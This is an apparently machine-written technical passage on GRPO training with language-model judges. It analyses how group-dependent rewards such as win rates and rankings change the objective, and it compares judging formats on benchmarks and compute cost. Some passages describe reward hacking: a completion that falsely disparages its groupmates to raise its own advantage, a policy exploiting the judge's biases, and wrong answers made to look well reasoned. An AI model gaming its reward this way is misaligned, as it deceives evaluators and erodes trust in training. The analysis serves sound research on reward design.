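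The method from Ono and colleagues weights each completion separately, so it can change the balance within a group. It calculates how far the reward model's final layer would have to change to reverse the sign of a completion's advantage. Completions whose sign is easy to reverse get less weight, or a negative weight. On the general instructions, the two policies reached 48.6 and 50.8 per cent. The calculation needs the reward model's internal features, so it cannot be applied directly to a language model that writes its verdicts. The method also still relied on the penalty for moving away from the reference model. When Ono and colleagues made that penalty very small, true quality collapsed with both their method and Dr. GRPO.

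## What is optimised when a reward depends on the rest of the group

A judge can change what GRPO optimises, even without making errors, if the reward it gives one completion depends on the others in the group. Win rates and rankings always depend on the other completions, and listwise scores may too.

### Why subtracting the mean is usually harmless

Each completion's contribution to the update is its advantage multiplied by the direction of parameter change that makes that completion more probable. These directions average to zero over completions sampled from the policy, because the probabilities of all possible completions always add up to 1. Subtracting the same number from every reward therefore does not change the average update. The number can vary between groups, as long as it does not depend on the completion whose reward it adjusts.

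In pointwise judging, the policy samples completions independently and the judge scores them separately, so a good completion is no more likely than a bad one to have high-scoring groupmates. The group mean also includes the completion's own reward, but *Le Critique* (2026) notes that this only multiplies the advantage by a constant.

Niu and colleagues warn that a single extreme score can shift the mean and bias the update. If seven completions score between 0.4 and 0.8 and the judge mistakenly gives the eighth 5.0, the mean rises above the other seven scores. But this mistake is as likely when the other completions are good as when they are bad, so it adds noise to their updates but no bias, at least when the formula doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

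Win rates violate the condition because the average reward of a completion's groupmates depends on that completion. In a group of eight, if a completion wins all seven of its comparisons, each groupmate loses one comparison to it, and the groupmates' win rates average 3/7. If it loses all seven, they average 4/7.

### Own value and effect on groupmates

Gao and colleagues prove what GRPO trains for in such cases. Their theorem assumes that the policy samples the completions independently and that the reward does not depend on the order of the groupmates. It uses two quantities for a completion $y$ in a group of $N$:

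$$\text{own}(y) = \mathbb{E}[r_1 \mid y_1 = y], \qquad \text{ext}(y) = \sum_{j=2}^{N} \mathbb{E}[r_j \mid y_1 = y].$$

The own value of a response $y$ is the average reward it receives when its groupmates are random samples from the policy. The second quantity is the average total reward those groupmates receive when $y$ is in the group. In pointwise judging, this average is the same for every $y$.

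RLOO subtracts the average of the groupmates' rewards, which is their total divided by $N-1$. The expected advantage of $y$ is therefore

$$\text{own}(y) - \frac{1}{N-1}\,\text{ext}(y).$$

Dr. GRPO's advantage is this multiplied by $(N-1)/N$, so it trains the policy in the same direction. In a group of eight, both methods give the effect on groupmates a weight of −1/7. A fixed baseline would give it a weight of 0. Optimising the group's average reward would require a weight of +1, because raising groupmates' rewards also raises the average.

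When groupmates' rewards have a negative weight, a completion gains by lowering them. Suppose one of eight completions in a listwise call includes a false claim that the others contain errors, and the judge therefore lowers the other seven scores by 0.10 each. The group mean falls by 0.0875, so the completion's Dr. GRPO advantage rises by 0.0875. It would have risen by the same amount if the judge had added 0.10 to the completion's own score. With a fixed baseline, the false claim would not change the completion's advantage. Gao and colleagues describe this competition within the group as a zero-sum tournament and compare it to spite in evolutionary biology, where an animal benefits by harming its rivals.

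The paper's training experiments use rewards for diversity and for matching a target distribution, not judges' comparisons. A diversity bonus works in the opposite way to a win, because two completions that differ both gain. Subtracting the group mean removes the shared part of that gain, which is all of it in a group of two. In a group of eight, 3/7 of the intended weight remains.

In one experiment, a 9-billion-parameter model chose among four options and earned a bonus for differing from its groupmates. In another, it was trained to reproduce the spread of answers that people in different countries gave to opinion surveys. With groups of two, GRPO raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, while Team-GRPO, the paper's corrected method, which uses a weight of +1, lowered it to 0.08. A third experiment multiplied scores from a pointwise reward model by each response's distance from its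 groupmates, and used a language-model judge only to evaluate the finished models. The evidence for win rates is the proof and exact calculations on small artificial cases.

### The win-rate case

With win rates as rewards, the own value of $y$ is the probability that it beats a fresh sample from the current policy. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this the winning probability of a response against a policy. The win rates in a group always add up to $N/2$, so the groupmates receive whatever $y$ does not:

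$$\text{ext}(y) = \frac{N}{2} - \text{own}(y).$$

Substituting this into the expected advantage gives

$$\text{own}(y) - \frac{1}{N-1}\left(\frac{N}{2} - \text{own}(y)\right) = \frac{N}{N-1}\left(\text{own}(y) - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

The update therefore promotes completions that beat the current policy more than half the time and penalises those that beat it less often, even though the group's average reward is always 1/2.

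Suppose a policy writes good answers 30 per cent of the time and bad ones otherwise. The judge always prefers a good answer to a bad one and picks at random between two of the same kind. The table shows what happens if training raises the share of good answers to 90 per cent.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of good answers | 30% | 90% |
| Expected win rate of a good answer | 0.85 | 0.55 |
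| Expected win rate of a bad answer | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Average reward | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Win rate against the original policy | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The policy has improved greatly, but its average reward has not changed because its opponents have improved with it.

When win rates are the only reward, the factor $N/(N-1)$ only makes the update larger. It matters when the code adds a reward that depends on one completion alone, such as a format reward. The win rate then has more weight than the designer specified, by a factor of 8/7 in a group of eight and 2 in a group of two.

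Gao and colleagues list the win rates in *Pref-GRPO* as "harmless alone" because the aim there is the quality of each image. Their correction, Team-GRPO, would not work for win rates. With a weight of +1, a completion's own value and its effect on groupmates add up to the same total for every completion, so every advantage would be zero and training would stop.

The same derivation applies to any rewards with a fixed total. For example, the listwise baseline used by Liu and colleagues spaces rewards evenly from 1 for first place to −1 for last, so they sum to zero regardless of the group's quality. Dividing by the standard deviation does not change the gradient's direction, because the standard deviation is the same for every strict ranking. The theorem does not quite cover ArenaRL, because the policy generates one member of each group by greedy decoding instead of random sampling.

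### Groups of two

Standard GRPO can train a policy to beat its current version even when the judge scores completions separately. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show this in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* for groups of two, where only the order of the scores matters. In that case, the reward part of the objective is the probability that an answer from the new policy outscores one from the old policy, minus the probability of the reverse. Apart from constants, this matches the objective of Nash learning from human feedback, which trains directly on pairwise preferences.

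This objective can favour an answer with a lower average score. Suppose the judge always scores answer A 0.60, but scores answer B 0.50 in 70 per cent of calls and 1.00 in the rest. B has the higher average, 0.65, but A wins 70 per cent of the comparisons, so standard GRPO with groups of two promotes A. If GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the objective is the average score again, and the update promotes B.

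Vojnovic and Yun also calculate where training settles when a question has only two possible answers, $a$ and $b$. Let $\gamma$ be the probability that $a$ beats $b$ minus the probability that $b$ beats $a$, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If $a$ is the preferred answer and the reference model gives it with probability $p$, the trained policy gives it with probability

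$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\beta}{\gamma} + \sqrt{\left(1-\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\right)^2 + \frac{4\beta p}{\gamma}}\right).$$

The paper gives 0.04 as the default value of $\beta$ in a widely used training library. With that value and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, a judge that prefers $a$ 60 per cent of the time produces a policy that gives $a$ 91 per cent of the time. If the judge prefers $a$ only 51 per cent of the time, the policy still gives it 62 per cent of the time. Without the penalty, any consistent preference would eventually push the probability of $a$ to 1.

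### Cycles and self-play

With cyclic preferences, a policy can keep beating its current version without making overall progress. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the policy gives A 80 per cent of the time and B and C 10 per cent each. If a comparison between identical answers counts as half a win, the expected win rates are 0.50 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.85 for C, so the update makes C more likely. Once C is the most common answer, B has the highest win rate, and once B is the most common, A does. The policy can therefore return to where it started. If it does, the updates cannot all have raised a single objective, because the same policy would have to score higher at the end than at the start.

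Gao and colleagues explain mathematically why an update based on win margins rotates the policy instead of increasing an objective. The matrix of second derivatives of any objective is symmetric, but the matrix of win margins is antisymmetric, because A's gain against B is B's loss.

Strictly, an objective exists only if every win margin equals the difference between two fixed scores. Even a perfectly consistent judge can fail to meet this condition. Suppose A always beats B and C, and B always beats C. Fixed scores would make A's margin over C larger than its margin over B, but the two margins are equal. This does little harm in practice, because A's expected advantage is never negative and the policy still moves towards A.

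Training a policy to beat its current version is a form of self-play, in which game-playing programs learn by playing against themselves. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that self-play assumes a version that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier ones, which is false in games with cycles.

There is still a good case for this aim. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) uses almost the same reward as *Pref-GRPO*, giving each sample the share of other samples from the same policy that it beats. Its goal is a minimax winner, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. If a reward function explains all the preferences, the minimax winner is the best policy under that function. If preferences are cyclic, no reward function can explain them, but a minimax winner still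 exists. In the example, it outputs A, B and C equally often.

Swamy and colleagues prove that a single policy playing against itself can find an approximate minimax winner. The guarantee covers the average of all the policies from training, but developers usually keep one late checkpoint, when the policy may still be cycling. Their experiments used simulated control tasks, not language models. For language-model judges that seldom produce cyclic preferences, self-play seems a sound aim, with the practical benefit that the opponents keep getting harder to beat.

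### Measuring progress

Because the average tournament reward stays flat, Yang and colleagues use tournament rewards only to check that the reward code is working normally, and they assess the policy on a separate benchmark. If the total reward rises, the policy may only have learned the required format, which earns a separate reward.

The average listwise score may understate progress if the judge scores each completion partly by comparison with the others. Suppose the judge subtracts half the average quality of a completion's groupmates from its score. If every completion improves by 0.20, the average score rises by only 0.10. The reward curve then understates the improvement, but the update still favours better completions.

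Comparing completions with fixed anchors solves the measurement problem. In the example of good and bad answers, the win rate against the original policy rises from 0.50 to 0.80. The reward then depends only on the completion and the anchors, so the condition for a harmless baseline holds again and training has a single objective, even when preferences are cyclic. However, the policy may become much better than its anchors, and a policy trained to beat one set of anchors may still lose to others.

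A developer who prefers win rates within the group can use the anchors for evaluation only. Every few hundred steps, a judge can compare the policy's answers on held-out prompts with those of several earlier checkpoints. If the latest policy beats the previous checkpoint but loses to an older one, training may be cycling. A different judge is better for this test, since the policy may have learned to exploit the training judge's biases.

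### The best of a bad group

Because GRPO promotes the best of a bad group, it can reinforce wrong answers. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, mention scores from language-model judges as a common case. Their method replaces the group mean with a minimum acceptable score whenever the mean is lower than that:

$$A_i = r_i - \max(r_{\min}, \bar r).$$

Suppose four answers score 1, 2, 2 and 3 out of 10, and CoRPO's minimum baseline is 5. Subtracting the mean gives advantages of −1, 0, 0 and 1, whereas CoRPO gives −4, −3, −3 and −2. CoRPO's update then makes all four answers less probable, but the group contains no better answer to make more probable. When the group's mean is above 5, the two methods give the same advantages.

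Garg and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models to rate proposed solutions to mathematics and coding problems. Models trained on coding did better on mathematics with CoRPO than with GRPO, and models trained on mathematics also did better on coding with CoRPO. The rewards were based on checkable answers, so the results do not show how well CoRPO works with a judge's scores. A threshold too high for the judge would penalise every answer to a hard prompt.

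CoRPO cannot work with rankings or win rates alone, because first place gets the same reward in every group, so the code would also need an absolute score. OpenPipe shows how to add an independent reward to each RULER score, but adding it does not protect against bad groups. If all eight completions fail an absolute test, they get the same added reward, which cancels when the code subtracts the group mean. The code would have to apply a threshold first, as CoRPO does, or drop the group.

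### Scores that change with the list

In listwise judging, replacing one completion can change the gap between the rewards of two others.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, measured a similar effect in a commercial model that classifies text by assigning a probability to each option on a list. They used texts for which the model had found both the correct label and its strongest rival plausible, and added a third option to the choice between them. On the two main datasets, this typically changed the odds between the original labels by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.7, more than repeating the same call did. The odds changed even when the added option was off-topic and received at most 0.1 per cent of the probability. When the added option resembled the wrong label, it took probability from that label and shifted the odds towards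 the correct one.

Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option almost eliminated the effect, but the model then chose the correct label 8.7 percentage points less often. The study used short labels and a specialised model, so it is only an analogy for judging long completions. Still, it suggests that scores that depend on the list can be more accurate than scores given separately, so this dependence alone is a poor reason to give up listwise judging.

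A developer can test a listwise judge by replacing one completion in a group and checking whether the gaps between the other completions' scores change more than they do when the judge scores the same group again. Gao and colleagues also give a correction that removes the incentive to lower groupmates' scores. For each completion, the code computes a baseline from the rewards its groupmates would get if that completion were left out of the group. With a pairwise judge, the code can calculate these rewards from the verdicts it already has. A listwise judge would have to read the group again with each completion left out in turn, so a group of eight would take nine calls instead of one.

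## What training comparisons show, and at what cost

A fair test of the three formats means training the same model separately with each and changing only how the judge produces the rewards. Liu and colleagues come closest, using the same judge and training queries for all three.

### One judge, three formats

The experiments used GRPO to train Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on 1,000 user queries, with the larger Qwen3-32B as the judge. In the pointwise runs, the judge gave each response a whole number from 1 to 10. In the listwise runs, it ranked the whole group, and in the pairwise runs, it compared every pair and could declare a tie. A fourth set of runs also used pairwise comparisons but discarded some verdicts to remove preference cycles. Each method ran five times with different random seeds. GPT-4.1 graded the trained policies on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user queries, and MT-Bench, a set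 of two-turn conversations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded them on WritingBench.

| Reward | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.1 ± 0.5 | 7.31 ± 0.04 | 6.74 ± 0.11 | 7.95 ± 0.02 |
| Pointwise | 48.4 ± 0.9 | 7.93 ± 0.07 | 7.39 ± 0.12 | 8.12 ± 0.08 |
| Listwise | 49.4 ± 1.2 | 7.33 ± 0.15 | 7.44 ± 0.10 | 8.24 ± 0.05 |
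| Pairwise win rates | 51.6 ± 1.0 | 7.58 ± 0.11 | 7.10 ± 0.19 | 8.44 ± 0.04 |
| Pairwise, cycles removed | 52.9 ± 1.1 | 8.06 ± 0.10 | 7.54 ± 0.34 | 8.56 ± 0.05 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across runs. With five runs per method, the 3.2-point lead of pairwise over pointwise on Arena-Hard has a standard error of about 0.6, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The one-point lead of listwise over pointwise has a standard error of about 0.7 and could easily be due to chance.

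Liu and colleagues report that pairwise judging generally does best, followed by listwise and then pointwise. Results on Arena-Hard and WritingBench fit that order, but those on MT-Bench do not. On MT-Bench's first turn, pointwise judging beat listwise by 0.60 and plain win rates by 0.35, both several times their standard errors. The best format therefore depends partly on what the benchmark measures.

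The team repeated the experiment with the smaller Qwen3-8B and GSPO, a variant of GRPO that limits how much the probability of a whole completion can change, rather than the probability of each token. The methods ranked in the same order on Arena-Hard, with pointwise at 50.2 per cent, listwise at 50.8, plain win rates at 51.9 and win rates with cycles removed at 52.5. Pointwise again beat plain win rates on the first turn of MT-Bench, by 7.32 to 6.89.

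The judge's instructions also differed between formats. The pairwise prompt set out five weighted criteria with detailed tips and put factual accuracy first, while the pointwise and listwise prompts named four criteria, starting with safety. In separate runs, the team tried other pairwise prompts, two of which had the same four criteria as the listwise prompt. Win rates from those two prompts gave Arena-Hard scores of 50.2 and 51.6, compared with 49.4 for listwise judging. With matching criteria, pairwise judging therefore leads listwise by 0.8 to 2.2 points. That range is uncertain, because the main pairwise prompt scored 50.6 in these runs and 51.6 in the main comparison.

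In the listwise runs, the judge had to return a strict order, so it could not report ties or unequal gaps. The result therefore provides little evidence about other listwise formats, such as scoring, as in RULER, or tiers that allow ties.

### Does removing cycles help?

Removing cycles raised the Arena-Hard score by 1.3 points over plain win rates, but another of the team's tests suggests that the real benefit is smaller. HodgeRank, a method for combining comparisons, finds the scores $s_i$ that minimise

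$$\sum_{i<j}(s_i - s_j - Y_{ij})^2,$$

where $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if response $i$ beats response $j$, −1 if it loses and 0 if they tie. The scores must add up to zero. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$s_i = \frac{w_i - l_i}{N},$$

where $w_i$ and $l_i$ are the response's wins and losses. After normalisation in standard GRPO, this is the same reward as a win rate that counts a draw as half a win. It leaves every cycle in place, yet it scored 52.5, only 0.4 points below the method that removes cycles. That gap is smaller than its standard error.

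The plain win-rate runs scored 51.6. If their code counted draws as losses, that may explain the 0.9-point difference from HodgeRank. If it gave draws half credit, the two rewards were identical and the difference is chance. Either way, half credit for draws is worth trying before adding a procedure to remove cycles.

### Four more comparisons

Four other projects report gains from comparing completions, each on a different kind of task.

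| Method | Task | Policy | Judge | Pointwise baseline | Comparative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groupwise Ranking Reward | Questions about images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | gpt-oss-20b | 52.3 | 54.7 |
| Tournament-GRPO | Research reports | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 42.8 | 46.3 (all pairs), 52.3 (best tournament) |
| ArenaRL | Travel planning | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-Max | 16.4 | 41.8 |
| RRC | Chat | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, trained to judge | 33.2 | 39.4 (41.3 with voting) |

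The scores measure different things, so they can be compared only within each row. For image questions, the score is the percentage of answers that are both correct and consistent with the reasoning given for them. For research reports, it is the Deep Research Bench score after one epoch, and the baseline is the best of five pointwise methods. The travel and chat scores are win rates against fixed baseline answers. All the policies are small by current standards, so the sizes of the gains may not carry over to larger models.

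The direction is the same in every row, but the gains range from 2.4 to 25.4 points. The largest gains come from experiments in which the runs differed in more than format.

### Grading by the training judge

In Tournament-GRPO, the model that supplied the training rewards also graded the finished policies, so a policy that had learned to exploit that model's preferences would have scored well on the test. To check for this, Yang and colleagues had a different model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, regrade the first-epoch policies. They also tested the policies on HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of medical questions.

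| Reward | First epoch | Second epoch | First epoch, other grader | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1 | – | 14.1 | 47.3 |
| Dr. GRPO, overall score | 36.0 | 37.4 | 28.1 | 50.0 |
| Dr. GRPO, item scores | 37.0 | 37.5 | 30.0 | 49.3 |
| GRPO, overall score | 38.6 | 32.1 | 30.5 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, item scores | 42.8 | 41.2 | 24.2 | 50.6 |
| GDPO, item scores | 40.6 | 50.7 | 33.5 | 48.2 |
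| All pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 | 35.5 | 51.7 |
| 1 tournament, two reports per call | 42.4 | 50.2 | – | 51.3 |
| 2 tournaments, two reports per call | 51.0 | 53.0 | – | 52.5 |
| 3 tournaments, two reports per call | 52.3 | 47.8 | – | 51.6 |
| 4 tournaments, two reports per call | 46.3 | 55.0 | – | 51.1 |
| 1 tournament, four reports per call | 48.8 | 53.1 | 38.6 | – |
| 2 tournaments, four reports per call | 50.0 | 53.6 | 42.0 | – |
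| 3 tournaments, four reports per call | 42.6 | 46.0 | 38.7 | – |
| 4 tournaments, four reports per call | 49.9 | 50.3 | 43.1 | – |

Of the tournaments, the other grader scored only those with four reports per call, and the HealthBench scores cover only those with two. Every comparative method the other grader scored beat every pointwise one, so matching the training judge's preferences does not explain the whole gain. But the order of individual methods changed a lot. GRPO with item scores fell from the best pointwise method to the worst, and three tournaments with four reports per call went from 3.7 points behind all pairs to 3.2 points ahead. On HealthBench Professional, the gap between the best pointwise method and all pairs was only 1.1 points.

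The main exception to the general pattern is GDPO, the pointwise method that normalises each rubric item separately. It scored 50.7 after the second epoch, about the same as all pairs (50.6), possibly because items with large score differences had become easy for the policy and GDPO gave more weight to the remaining, smaller differences. Yang and colleagues did not have the other model grade the second-epoch policies, so it is unclear whether GDPO's late gain depended on the grader.

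Each score comes from a single training run, which makes small gaps hard to interpret. The team tried ten tournament settings, including those in which the judge sees four reports at a time. Their second-epoch scores average 51.8, with a standard deviation of 3.1, and six of the ten beat GDPO. The paper highlights a lead of 4.52 points over the strongest baseline, but this compares the best of the ten settings with the single all-pairs run. The best setting leads GDPO by 4.38 points, while the average setting leads it by only about one point.

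Tournaments also scored higher than GRPO with item scores in two further sets of runs. With a 3-billion-parameter policy, tournaments scored between 45.9 and 48.9 after the second epoch, compared with 41.7. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge and the original policy size, they scored between 49.3 and 55.8, compared with 47.7. Neither set included GDPO or all pairs.

### Answers or whole trajectories

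ArenaRL reports the largest gains, but Zhang and colleagues gave its judge each agent's reasoning, tool calls and final answer, and gave the pointwise judge only the final answer. The two evaluators, Qwen3-Max and Claude Sonnet 4, graded the trajectories as well as the answers, so ArenaRL's training signal was closer than the pointwise one to what the test measured. Qwen3-Max was also ArenaRL's training judge.

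In a cleaner comparison from the later ArenaFlow experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained one policy with Pref-GRPO's win rates over all pairs and another with pointwise scores. The judge read only final answers in both cases. On travel planning, the all-pairs policy had a win rate of 32.2 per cent and the pointwise policy 16.4 per cent. The team also trained policies on research tasks and tested them on DeepResearch Bench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the all-pairs policy 34.1 and the pointwise policy 28.6. This smaller gap is probably more reliable, because Gemini had no part in the training.

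The pointwise baseline also looks unusually weak. On travel planning, it finished at its starting score of 16.4 per cent, even with groups of 16, while ArenaRL reached 20.8 per cent with groups of only two. On the team's research benchmark, the share of queries with a valid final answer fell from 32 per cent before reinforcement learning to 17 per cent after pointwise training, compared with 96 per cent for the all-pairs policy. A judge should give a missing answer a low score under any judging format, so the pointwise run may have had a problem besides imprecise scores.

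That fall also makes the published win rates on the research benchmark hard to compare, because they cover only valid answers. The benchmark has 100 queries, so the pointwise policy's win rate of 25.2 per cent is based on 17 valid answers, while ArenaRL's 64.3 per cent is based on 99.

ArenaRL's writing tasks need no tools, so their results avoid the problem of tool use. Across three writing benchmarks, the average score was 72.2 before reinforcement learning, 73.6 with pointwise GRPO and 80.3 with ArenaRL. ArenaRL beat GRPO by at least four points on nine of the ten component scores and tied with it on the tenth, answering open-ended questions.

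The choice of judge can also affect results. ArenaFlow's travel score was 55.4 per cent when trained with Qwen3-Max as the judge, 56.8 with GPT-5 and 59.6 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. One of the evaluators was from the same model family as Claude Sonnet 4.5, so shared preferences may explain some of the difference.

### Baselines that differ in other ways

In *Prioritizing the Best*, the formats differ in which answers the judge can reward. Groupwise Ranking Reward ranks only correct answers, while the pointwise baseline adds a score between 0 and 1 to every answer, right or wrong. This matters most when all eight answers are wrong, because groupwise ranking then gives them all a reward of zero and they have no effect on the policy. In the pointwise runs, the rewards for these answers differ only by the judge's scores. Standard GRPO enlarges these differences into full-sized advantages, so the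 policy can learn to make wrong answers look well reasoned.

A fairer baseline would add pointwise scores to correct answers only. Without that baseline, the 2.4-point gain could come from judging the answers together, from ignoring the wrong ones, or from both. The gain is also uneven across the five benchmarks. WeMath improved by 7.0 points, which accounts for more than half of the average gain, while MMMU-Pro fell by 0.2. With 500 questions from each benchmark, sampling error alone is about one point for each method's average, and the paper reports no error bars.

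RRC's headline result is a rise on AlpacaEval2 from 35.8 to 41.3 per cent, but the baseline is pairwise rather than pointwise. Its judge compares each response with one reference response from the current policy, and the reward is the probability the judge assigns to preferring the sampled response. Wang and colleagues also trained a conventional reward model that scores each response alone, and the policy trained with it reached 33.2 per cent.

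| Reward | Judge calls, group of 8 | AlpacaEval2 (%) | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional reward model | 8 | 33.2 | 49.8 |
| Probability of beating one reference | 8 | 35.8 | 48.3 |
| Wins over all pairs | 28 | 38.7 | 56.6 |
| Wins over 8 anchors | 64 | 39.4 | 58.1 |
| Wins over 8 anchors, 8 votes each | 512 | 41.3 | 59.8 |

These runs used the 8-billion-parameter judges and a policy that reasons before answering. The 5.5-point gain came with 64 times as many judge calls. Even the comparison with the conventional reward model does not isolate the effect of format, because the pairwise judge was trained on written explanations of people's preferences and the reward model was trained only on the preferences.

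The probability baseline also shows that a judge given two responses together can still provide a poor reward. When the judge reasons first, it usually reaches a firm conclusion, so the probability of its verdict is close to 0 or 1 and indicates little about the size of the difference. In an earlier test with 3-billion-parameter models, the pairwise judge was clearly better than the conventional reward model at picking the better response, but most of that advantage disappeared when its probabilities served as rewards.

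### Seeing answers together or using only their order

Most of these experiments both show the judge completions together and use only wins or ranks instead of its scores. Either change is possible without the other.

| | Code keeps the gaps between scores | Code uses only the order |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sees each completion alone | Standard pointwise judging | Win rates or ranks computed from pointwise scores |
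| Judge sees completions together | RULER, the ring of comparisons in Nemotron 3 Nano | Win rates from a pairwise judge, tournaments, strict listwise rankings |

In an ablation in the Pref-GRPO paper, Wang, Li and colleagues kept a pointwise reward model, which scores each image alone, but converted its scores into win rates by counting how many other images in the group each image outscored. This still reduced reward hacking compared with training on the raw scores.

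The conversion changes only the spacing between scores and adds no new information. The image with the higher score always wins, so the order stays the same, including any mistakes in it. Some of the benefit that Pref-GRPO attributes to pairwise judging can therefore come from limiting extreme scores.

GOPO, a method published in February 2026, belongs in the same cell because it trains only on the rank order of ordinary reward-model scores, with no judge comparing the completions. Producing the ranks takes little compute because it requires only one score per completion and a sort. The method suits a reward model whose ranking is more reliable than the gaps between its scores.

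Converting pointwise scores to ranks does not fully replace direct comparison, because two responses that both score an 8 remain tied, whereas a judge that sees them together may prefer one.

The missing comparison is between the two cells in the bottom row. A pairwise judge that scores both responses, like the one in ArenaRL, could supply both kinds of reward from the same calls. One policy would train on each response's average score and another on its rank. Any difference between the policies would come from ranking, which discards the gaps between scores, since the judge would be given the same text in both cases.

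### Calls, tokens and hours

The formats also differ greatly in how much computation they need. ArenaFlow reports judge calls, tokens and training time for four methods with groups of 16. Tournament-GRPO reports calls and training time with groups of eight. In the table, calls and tokens are per group.

| Experiment | Method | Judge calls | Judge tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaFlow, group of 16 | Pointwise | 16 | 36,000 | 57 min |
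| | All pairs | 120 | 484,000 | 2 h 2 min |
| | Seeded bracket (ArenaRL) | 30 | 190,000 | 1 h 16 min |
| | Seeded bracket with credit for steps and skills (ArenaFlow) | 31 | 246,000 | 1 h 22 min |
| Tournament-GRPO, group of 8 | Pointwise, average of five methods | 8 to 56 | – | 11.5 h |
| | 1 tournament | 7 | – | 59.7 h |
| | 2 tournaments | 14 | – | 62.9 h |
| | 3 tournaments | 21 | – | 67.8 h |
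| | 4 tournaments | 28 | – | 73.1 h |
| | All pairs | 28 | – | 88.6 h |

ArenaFlow's call counts match a single training step with eight groups, but the paper does not state whether the times also cover one step. The counts correspond to one call per comparison, whereas ArenaRL's method judges each pair in both orders, which would take 60 calls per group instead of 30.

In the ArenaFlow figures, judging all pairs used 7.5 times as many calls as pointwise judging. It used 13 times as many tokens, because each call contained two answers. Training took only about twice as long, since much of the time is spent generating completions and updating the policy. The bracket used a quarter as many calls as all pairs but 39 per cent as many tokens, because its judge read whole trajectories. Each call beyond the number used in pointwise judging added about ten seconds for the bracket and five for all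 pairs. Part of this difference may be due to the bracket's longer inputs and to its rounds, which must run one after another.

Neither paper measured a listwise judge, but its token use can be roughly estimated from the ArenaFlow figures. An average pointwise call used about 2,270 tokens, and a call with two answers used about 4,030. If the instructions are about the same length in both, each answer adds roughly 1,760 tokens and the rest of the prompt takes about 500. One call with all 16 answers would then use about 29,000 tokens, slightly fewer than the 36,000 for pointwise judging and about one seventeenth of the number for judging all pairs. The saving over pointwise judging would be substantial only if the shared instructions were long.

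The Tournament-GRPO training hours are a poor guide to how much time each judging format takes. A single tournament needed seven judge calls per group, fewer than any pointwise method, yet training took five times as long as the pointwise average. Each additional tournament added only three to five hours. Extrapolating to zero tournaments leaves about 55 hours that don't depend on the number of judge calls. Longer research trajectories or differences in how the team ran the judge could explain those hours.

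### Pointwise judging on the same budget

None of the experiments directly tests how well pointwise judging would do if it could use as many tokens as pairwise judging. In a group of eight, judging every pair means reading each completion seven times, so the same amount of reading would allow seven pointwise scores per completion.

Averaging those scores could remove much of the judge noise. In the earlier example where real differences made up 31 per cent of the variance in a group's scores, averaging seven independent scores for each answer would raise that share to 75 per cent. With groups of 16, the tokens that ArenaFlow's experiments used to compare all pairs would be enough to score each answer 13 times, which would raise the share to 85 per cent. Song and colleagues found that averaging also breaks most ties.

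Averaging repeated scores does not remove bias, however, and it helps only if the judge's replies vary. Tournament-GRPO set the judge's sampling temperature to zero, so testing repeated scoring there would require a higher temperature or varied prompts.

Tournament-GRPO compares methods at roughly equal judging budgets, although the paper does not present this as an equal-budget test. Scoring each rubric item separately takes 40 to 56 calls per group, with one report in each call. Comparing all pairs takes 28 calls with two reports in each, or 56 readings. The paper lists pointwise judging at eight calls per query, which is correct only for the pointwise methods that give one overall score.

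On this roughly equal budget, judging all pairs beat the better of GRPO and GDPO with item scores by 3.5 points after the first epoch, by 2.0 points under the other grader and by 1.1 points on HealthBench Professional. After the second epoch, GDPO was ahead by 0.1 points. The pairwise advantage is much smaller than in ArenaFlow's travel results, where judging all pairs used 13 times as many tokens. These are single runs, and item scoring uses the extra calls to judge different criteria instead of averaging out noise in the same score.

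A direct test would train one policy on the average of $N-1$ pointwise scores and another on win rates over all pairs, using the same judge, criteria and text. It would need several seeds because the differences in question are only a few points. A third policy, trained on the ranks of the averaged scores, would show whether any remaining pairwise advantage comes from seeing the completions together or only from discarding the gaps between their scores.
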